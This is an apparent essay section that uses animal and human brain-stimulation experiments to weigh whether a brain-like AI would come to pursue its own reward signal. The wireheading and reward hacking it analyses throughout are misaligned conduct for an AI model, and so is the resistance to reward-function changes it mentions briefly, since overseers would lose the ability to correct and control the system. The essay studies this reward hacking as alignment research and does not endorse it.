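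Experimenters have tested whether the desire for stimulation persists when it is punished. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, mice poked their noses into a hole to get bursts of light delivered to their dopamine neurons. Then, for three daily one-hour sessions, every third burst came with a shock to the feet. Some mice soon cut back, while others carried on. A clustering method sorted the mice into these two groups using three measures of their behavior, but such methods can divide animals into distinct groups even when the differences between them are gradual.

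The two groups had worked about equally hard in a test that required more and more effort for each burst until the mouse gave up. So how hard a mouse worked didn't predict whether it would put up with pain. A robot's effort to earn button presses may likewise be a poor guide to how much harm it would accept or do to get one.

### People with electrodes

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began implanting electrodes in patients in 1950. His best-known subject, whom he called B-19, was a 24-year-old man with epilepsy and a history of depression and drug abuse. For limited periods, Heath gave him a device with buttons that stimulated different parts of his brain. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, B-19 stimulated his septal area 1,200 times in one three-hour session, and 1,500 and 900 times on other occasions.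 He protested whenever Heath's staff took the device away.

B-19 said he felt pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal. The abstract of *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) also lists euphoria, relaxation and confidence. A passage quoted in BLTC's *Dr Robert Heath* describes elation so overwhelming that staff had to disconnect him.

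B-19 pressed 1,200 times in three hours, which averaged one press every nine seconds, slower than Olds's first rat. The electrode was in the septal area, where Olds's rats slowed down over a long day and where Routtenberg and Lindy's rats kept eating. Three hours is too short to tell whether B-19 would have slowed down too.

Other patients pressed their buttons for reasons that had little to do with pleasure. One man with narcolepsy, a disorder that causes sudden sleep, carried a portable stimulator for 17 weeks. He said his favorite button made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* recounts that the button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, which would be reason enough to press it. The abstract of Heath's *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a report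 on two patients, concludes that people will stimulate some regions often for reasons other than pleasure.

In 1963 Heath and two colleagues reported that after they switched off the current, a patient would keep pressing at the same rate, as many as 2,000 times, until someone told him to stop. He had gone seven hours without food and kept glancing at a tray of it. He later said he had known he could stop and eat. He may just have been doing what he thought the doctors wanted, though the same behavior in a rat would look like addiction.

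The clearest human case of compulsion is a 48-year-old woman at a different hospital, whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations. Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues reported the case in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (1986). According to excerpts in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she ran the stimulator at 75% of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength. The bursts didn't bring orgasm, and they sometimes disturbed her heart rhythm. At the worst times she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. A longer excerpt in Boing Boing's *Brain implant results in non-stop self-stimulation* (2008) adds that she developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and that she often tampered with the device.

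Her case shows that direct stimulation can crowd out much of a person's life, but not how often that happens. The detailed human reports cover only a handful of people, all of them ill, and Heath's are especially hard to trust. Many of his patients came from the back wards of a state mental hospital. B-19, a gay man, was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part in an experiment meant to make him heterosexual. Heath paid a prostitute to have sex with B-19 while the equipment recorded B-19's brain waves. The Independent's *The man who fried gay people’s brains* reports that Heath also tested a "brainwashing" drug on a prisoner for the CIA and denied it for decades.

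These ethical faults also weaken the data, because a man in custody has good reason to please the doctor in charge of him, both in how often he presses the button and in what he says he feels. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein criticized Heath for working without proper controls and for reading what he wanted into his results.

### Wanting and liking

The woman with the thalamic electrode and the man with narcolepsy both kept pressing for stimulation that never quite satisfied them. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, draws a distinction that helps explain this. *Wanting*, as he uses the word, is the pull that makes an animal pursue something, while *liking* is the pleasure it gets from having it. The two usually occur together, but they depend on partly different brain processes, and experimenters can separate them.

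Researchers measure liking in a rat by squirting food into its mouth and watching how it reacts. The reactions resemble those of people, who lick their lips at sugar and spit out quinine. Macmillan's *12-6 Reward*, a textbook chapter, describes rats that stopped wanting food and stopped eating after damage to their dopamine pathway. When food reached their mouths, they acted as though they still liked it.

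In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) let rats approach a metal rod that gave them an electric shock, and used light to stimulate neurons in the central amygdala each time a rat chose to touch it. The rats became attracted to the rod. They went back for more shocks, got past a barrier to reach it, and sought out cues they associated with the shocks. Stimulating only the neurons with D1 dopamine receptors was enough to produce the attraction.

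Shizgal gives a human example. In one study people addicted to heroin worked hard for low doses of morphine, yet they gave those doses a rating of zero, both for how much they liked them and for what they would pay. They rated salt water the same, but wouldn't work for it. At higher doses their ratings caught up with their behavior. (Berridge interprets these data differently.)

The distinction matters for Turner's guess that most people would take the pleasure of pizza over the pizza itself. If Berridge is right, what someone enjoys is an unreliable guide to what reward has trained them to pursue. Nothing in the tidying robot's design corresponds to enjoying the current, but a value function that scores the shorted wire at 100 is enough to make it short the wire.

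### How strong the drive is

A strong wireheading drive would exclude all other aims. The six rats that ignored their food came closest to having one, along with Olds's hypothalamic rats, which stopped only to sleep. Even the sleep may not reflect a competing desire, since an exhausted animal can't press. But most of the animals weighed stimulation against other things, and gave it up when the current was weak, when getting it took a lot of work or meant painful shocks, or when sugar was available.

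Rats also did not try to collect as much reward as possible. Shizgal reports that once a burst of stimulation exceeds a certain length, rats have no preference between it and a longer burst of the same strength. An agent that cared about total reward would choose the longer one.

This offers little reassurance about a robot with a button, because how strong a drive looks depends on what other rewards are available. Lenoir and colleagues' rats learned to prefer the cocaine lever when the other lever gave them nothing. When the other lever gave sweet water, they chose cocaine only about one time in six. In Byrnes's setup, the designers turn off the robot's other sources of reward, so it is like a rat with no sweet water. A wireheading drive that would be weak in a creature with many desires could then determine everything the robot does.

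The robot would also lack most of what makes a rat stop, such as hunger and the need for sleep. Olds found that some rats' interest in stimulation depended on their other drives. One castrated rat pressed readily for 15 microamperes when it had enough testosterone, but wouldn't press even for 55 when it didn't. A rule that gives a reward of 10 for every press wouldn't make the robot's interest rise and fall like that.

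The experiments are least informative about how a robot would first come to short the wire. Every animal had felt the current before anyone measured how much it wanted more, and Olds placed his pedal where a rat could hardly avoid stepping on it. The results are therefore evidence about what happens after a robot shorts the wire by accident, and they fit Byrnes's view that wireheading tends to sustain itself once it begins. They don't show whether a robot that had never felt the current, but understood what it would do, would decide to try it.

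## Whether animals want the lever or only what it delivers

A rat that presses a lever thousands of times an hour may want the current. It may also have come to want the lever itself, or it may press out of habit, without wanting anything. Counting presses can't distinguish these possibilities, because the lever and the current always come together, like the robot's button and its reward signal.

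Psychologists have three main ways to test whether an animal wants the lever or only what it delivers. In *extinction*, they stop delivering the outcome and measure how long the animal keeps pressing. In *devaluation*, they make the outcome less attractive while the lever is absent, for example by letting the animal eat its fill, and then return the lever. In a *conditioned reinforcement* test, they see whether the animal will learn a new action that produces the cue, such as the sight of the lever, but not the outcome.

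| Test | Animal that wants the lever | Animal that wants the outcome | Animal with a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Stops as the lever loses value | Stops once it expects nothing | Stops slowly |
| Devaluation | Keeps pressing at first | Stops at once, if it knows the outcome is now worth less | Keeps pressing at first |
| Cue alone | Works for it | Doesn't work for it | Doesn't work for it |

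Experimenters usually withhold the outcome during the devaluation test, so the animal's first presses reflect what it wanted when the test began rather than something it has just learned.

### When the current stops

Self-stimulation can stop abruptly. Olds recalled that when he switched off the current, his first rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Saunders, Richard and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons create Pavlovian conditioned stimuli with circuit-defined motivational properties*, made rats' dopamine neurons sensitive to orange light, and the rats worked hard to receive it. When the researchers switched to a blue laser, the rats soon gave up.

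The rats may still have cared about the lever, because a lever's value can fall quickly. With a learning rate of 0.5, seven presses without reward reduce a value of 10 to less than 0.1. Rossi and colleagues switched which of two levers delivered light, and the three mice they tested changed their preference to match. This rules out a permanent attachment to the first lever, but not one that fades when the lever stops working.

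It is harder to explain why Olds's rat started again after a single free pulse, an effect known as *priming*. The rat hadn't pressed for that pulse, so under the simple learning rule, the lever's value shouldn't recover. In the 1960s the psychologist J. A. Deutsch proposed that each pulse both rewards the rat and creates a brief appetite for the next one. When the current stops, the appetite fades, and a free pulse restores it. On this theory the rat stops because time has passed since the last pulse, even if it hasn't learned that the lever no longer works. Experiments support this. When experimenters remove the lever for a while and return it with the current off, the rat presses about as little as if it had spent that time pressing without result.

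Another explanation is that brain stimulation and food may affect behavior differently because of how they arrive. A rat working for food is usually hungry and has to walk to a tray and eat, whereas current arrives the instant the rat presses and meets no bodily need. Some experimenters fitted rats with tubes so that each press squirted food straight into the mouth. Like rats pressing for current, these rats learned fast, stopped fast and needed priming, and the resemblance was closest in rats that had unlimited food outside the sessions. Brain stimulation therefore needn't have any special effect on appetite, though a taste of food might whet a well-fed rat's appetite much as Deutsch described.

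A rat might also take a free pulse as a sign that the current is back on. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the experiments Shizgal describes, free stimulation also made thirsty rats choose more stimulation over water.

### Making the outcome worth less

Experimenters have no simple way to satiate a rat with current, so most devaluation experiments use food. Byrnes discusses several in *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*. In one, by the psychologist Bernard Balleine, rats pressed a lever to get access to a food compartment and then had to push open a flap. Rats that learned this while very hungry still pressed the lever often when Balleine later tested them full, but they didn't go into the compartment. Rats that trained full and were tested hungry pressed slowly but often opened the flap.

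Another experiment, by Balleine and his colleague Anthony Dickinson, points to an explanation for the full rats' behavior other than the apparent ones, attachment to the lever or habit. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. When tested thirsty, they pressed no more than they pulled, as if they didn't know that sugar water is especially good when they're thirsty. Other rats, which had already drunk sugar water while thirsty in sessions with no lever or chain, pressed much more than they pulled.

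The rats had no lever in those earlier sessions, so the sessions must have changed how much sugar water was worth to a thirsty rat, not the value of the lever. The planner in a brain-like learner could make the same mistake, because the value function's score for sugar water can be out of date. A full rat may set off toward food and discover only when it gets close that it no longer wants it.

Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and threw up that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the fruit at the stalls.

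### A lever that predicts salt

But an animal's desires sometimes change before it has any experience to learn from. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained rats with a metal lever that slid out of the wall with a sound. Each time it appeared, a tube then squirted salt water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever was followed by sugar water, which they liked, and a third by nothing.

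After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt. None of the rats had ever been short of salt. The next day the researchers presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They ignored the third lever as before. Several days later, when their salt levels had recovered, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever, even though they hadn't tasted the strong solution again.

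Temporal-difference learning on its own predicts that the rats should have stayed away from the salt lever, because the lever's value would not change until they tasted the salt and found it pleasant. Suppose the lever has a value of −10, and the taste of salt suddenly becomes worth +10. With a learning rate of 0.5, the lever's value would still be −10 before the first pleasant taste, then rise to 0 after the first and to 5 after the second.

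Byrnes attributes the result to an innate brain circuit that responds differently to the same learned expectation ("salt is coming") when the body lacks salt. He thinks this works mainly for things that are about to happen. The salt arrived as the lever withdrew, whereas Dickinson and Balleine's thirsty rats had to press, walk over and open a flap before they could drink.

The salt experiment gives some support to both answers. The lever's appeal depended on how valuable the salt was to the rats at that moment, but they gnawed the lever itself. The tidying robot has no equivalent of the salt circuit, so it would have to learn from experience that a press had become less valuable.

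### Rats that gnaw the signal

Many animals approach objects that signal something good, such as food, water, warmth, access to a mate, or rewarding brain stimulation. This behavior, called *sign-tracking*, is odd because the food arrives whatever the animal does, so approaching or gnawing the signal doesn't help the animal get it.

Not every animal approaches the lever. Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, showed rats a lever for eight seconds and then delivered food to a tray elsewhere. They used two lines of rats bred over 20 generations for how much they explored a new place. The more exploratory rats rushed to the lever and handled it. The others learned just as quickly that the lever meant food, but they went to the tray and waited, which is known as *goal-tracking*.

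The researchers then let the rats poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear briefly, without food. Both lines poked more than rats for which the lever had never predicted food, but the effect was larger in the sign-trackers. So the goal-trackers also valued the lever somewhat, though less than the sign-trackers did.

The dopamine response also differed between the two lines. In sign-trackers, the burst of dopamine shifted over several days from the food to the lever, as temporal-difference learning predicts. In goal-trackers, the response to the food did not shrink, even though the rats had come to expect the food. A drug that blocks dopamine prevented the sign-trackers from learning their behavior. The goal-trackers hardly responded while on the drug, but they had evidently still been learning, because when they were tested without it, they went to the tray as readily as rats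 that had never received it.

Ordinary laboratory rats showed the same split, with six becoming sign-trackers and five becoming goal-trackers. This split resembles the distinction between a learner's world-model and its value function. A goal-tracker knows what the lever predicts but is not much attracted to it, just as the robot might know about the wire without wanting to short it.

One would expect a sign-tracker to be slower to lose interest in the lever when the food loses its value. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports this finding in its title. Other groups have reported it too, but *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* notes that a later experiment contested it.

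Sign-tracking depends on the kind of cue as well as the kind of rat. In *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking*, Roughley and Killcross (2019) used a lever to produce sign-tracking and a clicking sound to produce goal-tracking. A rat can approach and bite a lever, but not a click. A button on a wall is more like the lever, which fits Byrnes's expectation that a visible press would gain value.

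### Pairing a cue directly with dopamine

The lever's appeal might depend on the food's taste, its smell, or the way it fills the stomach. Saunders and colleagues removed all three by giving rats no food or drink in their experiment. Instead, they turned on a light and a tone for seven seconds, and two seconds in they began stimulating the rat's dopamine neurons with a laser. Other rats got the same cues and stimulation at separate times.

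The rats that received the cue, a light and tone, together with the laser soon began to move when the cue came on, usually before the laser started. If the laser reached neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a region of the midbrain, the rats approached the cue light and later learned to press a lever that turned on the cue but not the laser. If it reached neurons in the neighboring substantia nigra, they ran in circles, didn't approach the light, and wouldn't press the lever.

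Yet both groups worked equally hard for the stimulation itself. An animal can therefore want stimulation without wanting the cue that signals it. The rats with ventral tegmental stimulation also worked for the cue, much as Byrnes expects a brain-like learner to value the button. But after a single session of 25 cues without laser stimulation, their response to the cue had returned to its level on the first day of training.

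Cues also affect self-stimulation while it is happening. In *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement*, rats poked their noses into a hole to get one-second bursts of light that stimulated their dopamine neurons. Extra pokes during a burst had no effect. Rats that received a sensory cue with each burst made many more of these extra pokes than rats that received the stimulation alone. A button that clicks and lights up might attract more effort than one that delivers the same reward without those cues.

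By contrast, *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which dopamine stimulation helped rats learn what a cue predicted but didn't make the cue valuable. The stimulation was meant to resemble a natural prediction error, whereas Saunders and colleagues mostly used five-second bursts, which they acknowledge don't fully mimic natural activity. This difference may explain some of the disagreement.

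### Blocking, and how to undo it

Byrnes's argument that the button keeps its value relies on blocking, which the psychologist Leon Kamin demonstrated in rats in the 1960s. Kamin first followed a noise with an electric shock until the rats feared the noise. He then presented the noise and a light together, followed by the same shock. When he later turned on the light alone, these rats showed little fear of it. Other rats, which had been shocked only after the noise and light together, feared the light a great deal, even though both groups had experienced the light with the shock equally often.

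Kamin also found that if he made the shock stronger when he added the light, the rats did learn to fear the light, because the stronger shock surprised them.

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tested whether a burst of dopamine could replace surprise in learning. Rats first learned that a sound meant sugar water at a port. The researchers then paired the sound with a flashing light and gave the same sugar water. Normally, rats would learn little about the light because the sound already predicted the sugar water. But in one group, the researchers stimulated the dopamine neurons for a second each time the sugar water arrived, as if the reward were better than expected.

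When the light later came on alone, these rats spent more time at the port than two control groups, one that lacked the light-sensitive protein and one that received its stimulation between trials. The difference was clear the first time the light appeared, but over all three test trials it fell just short of statistical significance.

Steinberg and colleagues conclude that the stimulation acted as a prediction error. It doesn't seem to have made the sugar more enjoyable. The researchers gave other rats two flavors of sugar water that they liked equally, and stimulated their dopamine neurons while they drank one of them. The rats went on liking the two flavors equally. The researchers also doubt that the rats came to expect the stimulation as a second, separate reward, because if cues could gain value independently in that way, blocking wouldn't happen.

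The same method also slows extinction. When the researchers replaced the sugar water with plain water, or with nothing, most rats soon lost interest in the sound. Rats that received dopamine stimulation when the sugar was due kept going to the port for longer. The effect lasted into the next day, without further stimulation.

These rats went to where the sugar arrived, as goal-trackers do, but Flagel and colleagues found that goal-trackers could learn with their dopamine blocked. The two findings are compatible if a dopamine burst can cause this kind of learning but isn't necessary for it.

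Blocking gives the robot only fragile protection against valuing the circuit behind the button. Suppose the button is worth 10, and the robot has since learned about the circuit, which is worth 0. If a fault then makes one press deliver 20, the prediction error is 20 − 10 = 10. With a learning rate of 0.5 and an equal split between the two concepts, each gains 2.5, so the circuit's value rises from 0 to 2.5. This can happen without the robot shorting the wire, as long as an unexpectedly large reward arrives while it is thinking about the circuit.

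### Whether rats know what they are pressing for

A rat working for food seems to expect that particular food. A rat working for dopamine stimulation might expect something equally specific, or the stimulation might just make pressing more likely without the rat expecting anything. Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment to find out which, reported in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*.

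The rats first learned that one sound meant sugar pellets and another meant one second of dopamine stimulation. Separately, they learned to press one lever for pellets and another for stimulation. In the final test, the rats could press either lever while the sounds played, but neither lever produced anything. If the stimulation sound makes a rat expect stimulation specifically, the rat should press the stimulation lever. If the sound has only gained general value, the rat should press both levers more.

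Six rats received stimulation at 20 pulses per second, close to how fast dopamine neurons fire after an unexpected reward. Five received 50 pulses per second, which is faster than these neurons normally fire but typical of self-stimulation experiments.

| | 20 pulses per second | 50 pulses per second |
|---|---|---|
| One press per burst | Rats pressed | Rats pressed |
| Five or ten presses per burst, on average | Pressing was weak | Rats pressed about as hard as for food |
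| Stimulation sound in the final test | No clear effect on either lever | More pressing on the stimulation lever |

So the rats treated the faster stimulation as a particular reward, like a kind of food. They took the slower stimulation only when it required little work. That they took it at all agrees with the finding of Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, that bursts of natural length are enough to reinforce an action.

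The slower stimulation, at 20 pulses per second, was still strong enough to affect learning. In a blocking experiment with nine other rats, Millard and colleagues found that it made the rats learn about a redundant sound. The researchers then made the rats sick after they ate the food paired with the sound, and the rats spent less time at the food port when they heard it. The stimulation had led them to learn which food was coming, although they would hardly have worked for the stimulation itself.

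The researchers also recorded from the dopamine neurons. Both rates produced about the same number of nerve impulses over the second, because the neurons couldn't keep up with the faster pulses. But at the faster rate more impulses came early and close together, which released considerably more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives signals from these neurons. Millard and colleagues conclude that fast stimulation creates a sensory event that the rat can want, and that nothing like it occurs in ordinary learning. Each group had only five or six rats, so the result needs repeating, although another group trained at the slower rate behaved the same way.

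### Levers, outcomes and the reward signal

The best evidence that animals come to value the button itself is that sign-trackers, and rats that pressed for a light and tone after dopamine stimulation, worked for a cue when it brought nothing else. Other rats seemed to value the outcome. The strongest examples are the thirsty rats, which changed how they used a lever after learning more about sugar water, and the rats that responded to fast stimulation as they did to food. Habit alone explains neither group well, though it may account for some of the pressing in long sessions.

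A general answer is unlikely because individuals differ. Two rats with the same history of levers and food can be attracted to different things, and so might two robots with the same history of button presses, if their designers connected the parts differently. The differences also depend on the situation. Robinson and Berridge tested most of their rats beforehand and found both sign-trackers and goal-trackers, but all of them approached the salt lever when they needed salt.

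Wanting the outcome is also different from wanting the reward signal. A goal-tracker wants food, which comes before the dopamine in the chain of causes. The slower stimulation in Millard and colleagues' experiment is probably the closest equivalent to the robot's reward signal, because it changed what the rats learned. The rats showed little interest in obtaining it, which supports Turner's claim that a signal can shape a learner without becoming its aim. The faster stimulation became an aim once it was strong enough for the rats to notice as an event in its own right. The robot might never notice a number in its reward channel in that way unless it could read its own reward record or infer the number's existence from other evidence.

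## When a learner forms beliefs about its own reward, and what those beliefs change

A robot that can read might learn about its reward channel from a manual without ever noticing the signal. To act on the manual for the sake of reward, it would need a concept of its reward, a belief that some action, such as shorting the wire, would produce that reward, and a value function that scores the result highly. These can develop at very different times, so a robot could have the concept and the belief for years without valuing the result.

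### Knowing about reward without wanting it

Byrnes thinks a robot with no concept of reward can't want reward. A reader of his chapter on motivation suggested that someone who likes two species of cat must in some sense already like a third, similar species they have never come across. Byrnes answered that they neither like nor dislike it, though they would like it if they ever thought of it. Similarly, if you asked someone whether they found their boyfriend cute a year before they knew he existed, they would say no.

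Once the robot has the concept, its beliefs about reward come from its world-model and its desires come from its value function, and the two learn separately. This is why wanting something doesn't make a learner believe it. For example, people who want a wallet full of money don't keep opening an empty one expecting to find some. Byrnes thinks the reverse is mostly true too, so a learner's belief that something would bring reward mostly doesn't make the learner want it.

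His example is cocaine, which he has never taken. He is confident that it would give him intense feelings, but he feels more or less neutral when he imagines taking it. He concludes that credit assignment responds strongly to first-hand experience but not to hearsay or to neuroscience papers on how cocaine acts in the brain, so people get addicted by using cocaine and not by reading about it.

The example is weaker than it looks. People who feel neutral about cocaine could be attracted to it and equally afraid of it, since most have heard plenty of bad things about it. Many people who try cocaine for the first time have also heard that it feels good, so hearsay probably motivates people somewhat, though far less than addiction does. This is consistent with Byrnes's wording ("strongly").

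How much a belief about reward matters also depends on how the learner scores its plans. One design chooses the action a with the highest value of

E[R | a]

where R is the reward signal it expects to receive. Another chooses the action with the highest value of

E[U(future) | a]

where U is its present measure of how good a future is. Suppose both learn that shorting the wire would deliver a reward of 100. The score for shorting the wire rises to 100 at once in the design that predicts R. In the other, it rises only if U already favors a future with a shorted wire, or something that future contains. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, calls the design with U an observation-utility agent. Byrnes considers a brain-like learner closer to this design, except that experience keeps adjusting U to match the reward function.

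A belief about reward can still change what such a learner does, because it may concern something the learner already wants. Another reader of the chapter gave the example of an AI playing a video game, which can avoid a dangerous enemy without first losing to it, because the AI wants to win and can see that the enemy would prevent this. In the same way, a robot that wants tidy rooms might learn that somebody plans to change its reward function, and resist because the change would lead to fewer tidy rooms. Byrnes agreed that an AI with preferences about the future would want control of any such switch.

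### Turner's forecast and his revision

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner expected concern for reward to stay secondary because it would form late. By the time the robot understood what reward was, it would already care about putting trash away, and it would see that coming to care about reward would make it stop.

He advised keeping the button away from the robot until it could model what pressing the button would do to it, and compared this to keeping cocaine out of a crib until the child can understand addiction. When he repeated the prediction in a discussion, another participant disagreed and expected a program like Agent57, which DeepMind built to play difficult video games, to press the button repeatedly as soon as it worked out how, much as the salt-starved rats approached a lever they had always avoided. But those rats probably had an innate circuit that made the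 expectation of salt attractive. The comparison holds for an AI only if its design also makes the expectation of reward attractive, as a planner that scores predicted reward would.

In December 2025 Turner withdrew part of his argument. He had reasoned that reward-seeking would have to start early in reinforcement learning to become a system's main goal, and that early on the system wouldn't know about reward. The second claim seems to fit people, who value their friends and interests long before they hear about the brain's reward system, but language models are trained on text about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. They can therefore think about reward from the first training episode, and training can strengthen those thoughts. Turner says he didn't understand language models deeply in 2022 and had been picturing a robot trained with a button.

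He now thinks direct pursuit of reward is more likely than he did then, and gives two further reasons. First, models read that smart AIs always try to get reward, so a model that regards itself as a smart AI may do the same. Second, he now thinks that someone who wanted a language model to put reward first could easily make it do so, either by telling it to or by training it on the answers it gives under that instruction.

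Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer unless someone sets out to make one. If one did appear, it would matter whether the result could be repeated in a model that had never read about AI. If it couldn't, the likely cause would be what the original model had read, and reinforcement learning alone might not have been enough.

### A robot that has read about AI

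Byrnes's learner is more like a language model than a child in that it could learn about reward before it forms any values. *Reward button alignment* calls for an AI that already understands the world before the first press, and such an AI could easily have read about reward. If the designers have also reset its value function, it has no attachment to trash that could keep reward a secondary concern. Turner's 2022 forecast relied on values forming before the concept of reward.

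But some of Turner's reasons for revising it don't apply to brain-like learners. After its initial training, a language model produces the text it predicts, so a stereotype about AIs can turn directly into behavior. Byrnes argues that brains don't work this way, and that people imitate others only when they want to. A brain-like robot that read many stories about reward-seeking AIs would form a belief about how AIs behave, but no particular urge to imitate them. It also wouldn't put reward first because someone told it to, unless it had a motive to obey. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes calls language models and reinforcement-learning agents "profoundly different algorithm classes" and warns against extrapolating from one to the other.

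Turner's point that thoughts about reward can gain strength from the start applies to both, as long as the learner has those thoughts when reward arrives. For a brain-like learner, their timing matters a great deal. Suppose each press brings a reward of 10, the learning rate is 0.5, and the concepts in mind share the credit equally. If the robot thinks about its reward circuit during the first press and never again, the button and the circuit each gain 2.5 in value. The button's value then rises to 6.25, 8.125 and eventually 10, while the circuit's stays at 2.5. If the thought first occurs at the seventh press, blocking limits the circuit's value to about 0.04.

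The early gain may not be permanent. If the robot thinks about the circuit during a later press, it expects a reward of 12.5 but gets 10, so both concepts lose a little value. But a robot that had read about reward buttons might well think about its own circuit the first time it saw someone reach for a button.

### Clouds and cigarettes

Byrnes's dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist includes two stories about people who learn where their reward comes from. In one, told by the optimist, a hidden experimenter rewards someone for looking at wispy clouds. The pessimist objects that this person would like *looking at* clouds, not the clouds themselves, just as he himself likes putting his head on a soft pillow but doesn't care about pillows he can't use. He also objects that a smart AI would have a decent idea of what caused its reward.

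The optimist accepts that the AI would know this, so he has the experimenter come out and explain the implant. The person might then take some interest in the remote control, but they would still like looking at clouds and wouldn't immediately want the remote above everything else.

An experiment on rats gives the optimist some support. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes how Parkinson and colleagues taught rats that a visual cue came before sugar water, then gave them the sugar water with a chemical that made them sick. The rats still pressed a lever to see the cue, so they had evidently come to value it apart from the sugar, as the person in the story had come to value the clouds. The comparison isn't exact, because the rats learned that the sugar had become unpleasant, while the person learns how the experimenter produced the reward.

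The pessimist answers with the example of a smoker who has never heard of e-cigarettes. A friend tells the smoker that e-cigarettes satisfy in all the same ways as ordinary cigarettes but are cheaper and healthier. If the smoker believes this, they will want to try one. The optimist replies that the smoker would still feel an urge to smoke on seeing their usual brand. The pessimist thinks such an urge would pass and wouldn't decide a carefully considered choice. If the friend offered to replace the smoker's cigarettes with e-cigarettes permanently, and the smoker were completely certain that the claims were true, he expects the smoker would accept. He expects an AI to take over its reward button for the same reason.

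The pessimist says that the friend's description connects the new idea of an e-cigarette to things the smoker already values. If the taste is worth 3, the relief 4, and the lower cost and better health together 3, the e-cigarette scores 10. An ordinary cigarette has the same taste and relief, plus the appeal of being a real cigarette. If that appeal is worth 2, the cigarette scores 9 and the smoker switches. If it is worth 4, the cigarette scores 11 and the smoker stays with cigarettes.

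The optimist says the pessimist has only assumed that this appeal is small. He adds that the same argument would prove that an AI that wants paperclips would give them up for reward, although a plan without paperclips should look bad to it. The pessimist concedes this and offers another example, a button that produces the same bodily feeling as a massage chair. He expects people to be indifferent between the two. The optimist replies that the button still provides the bodily feeling, which comes before the reward and has probably received most of the credit, so the example doesn't show that anyone wants reward without sensation. The pessimist concedes this too.

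By this stage the pessimist no longer thinks that an AI would abandon all its other goals to pursue reward as soon as it understood where reward came from. The optimist accepts that the AI would understand its situation, and he nearly accepts that its motives would come to concern outward results, even if it started with good intentions. Later they agree that the AI would be unlikely to remain indifferent to people's feedback. It might care about feedback explicitly, or it might come to dislike cheating that people could detect, which is much the same.

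The smoker's new desire comes from a description, so Byrnes's cocaine example doesn't cover every case. But the description works by referring to satisfactions the smoker has already had. If someone tells the robot that shorting the wire has the same effect as pressing the button, shorting the wire may become somewhat appealing by association. The appeal is much weaker if the robot mostly values the idea of the button going down, because shorting the wire doesn't move the button.

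### What people learn from being told

Atlas, Doll and colleagues (2016) compared instruction with experience directly in *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*. They showed people two pictures, one of which came with a mild electric shock about a third of the time. The pictures swapped roles three times. The researchers announced each swap to one group and left the other to discover it. They measured skin conductance, which rises when someone expects a shock, and focused on the 20 people in each group who had clearly learned the original arrangement.

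In the group that heard the announcements, the responses reversed immediately, before the newly dangerous picture had come with any shock. The researchers fitted the data with a prediction-error rule and an extra parameter, ρ (rho), which is 1 if an announcement completely swaps the expectations attached to the two pictures and 0 if it changes nothing. The best fit was 0.943 for the instructed group and 0 for the other. When they fitted each person separately, the instructed group averaged 0.69, but the announcements affected some people much more than others.

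In brain scans, activity in the striatum and orbitofrontal cortex, which help people learn what things are worth, followed the instructions. Activity in the amygdala, which helps detect threats, followed the shocks and did not change with the instructions. *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses*, a review, adds that heart-rate and pupil responses can also reverse as soon as people are told about a swap. So instructions seem to change some of the brain's learning systems immediately and leave others unchanged.

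This is less of a problem for Byrnes than it first appears, because the people in the experiment had already felt the shocks, and the announcements only told them which picture to worry about. A brain-like learner could make the same adjustment by updating its world-model. The optimist similarly says that a warning sign puts people off poisoned brownies because it makes them think of a painful death, which already seems bad to them, though they may still feel an urge to eat one.

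Other experiments use things that participants have never encountered. *A Patchier Picture Still* describes a study by Gregg and colleagues in which some participants read a single sentence describing one fictitious tribe as peaceful and civilized and another as savage. Others went through 240 trials that paired the tribes with those ideas. Both groups then took a test of automatic attitudes, based on how quickly people sort words into categories. The sentence had as strong an effect as the 240 trials. *Learning via instructions about observations* mentions an earlier finding that seeing such pairings had no additional effect on people who already knew about them.

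So descriptions can change even quick, automatic evaluations, and Byrnes's claim would be wrong if it meant that only experience can affect value. But "peaceful" and "savage" already had value for the participants, as health and relief did for the smoker. And someone can think well of a fictitious tribe without wanting to do anything about it, so these tests are a poor measure of desire.

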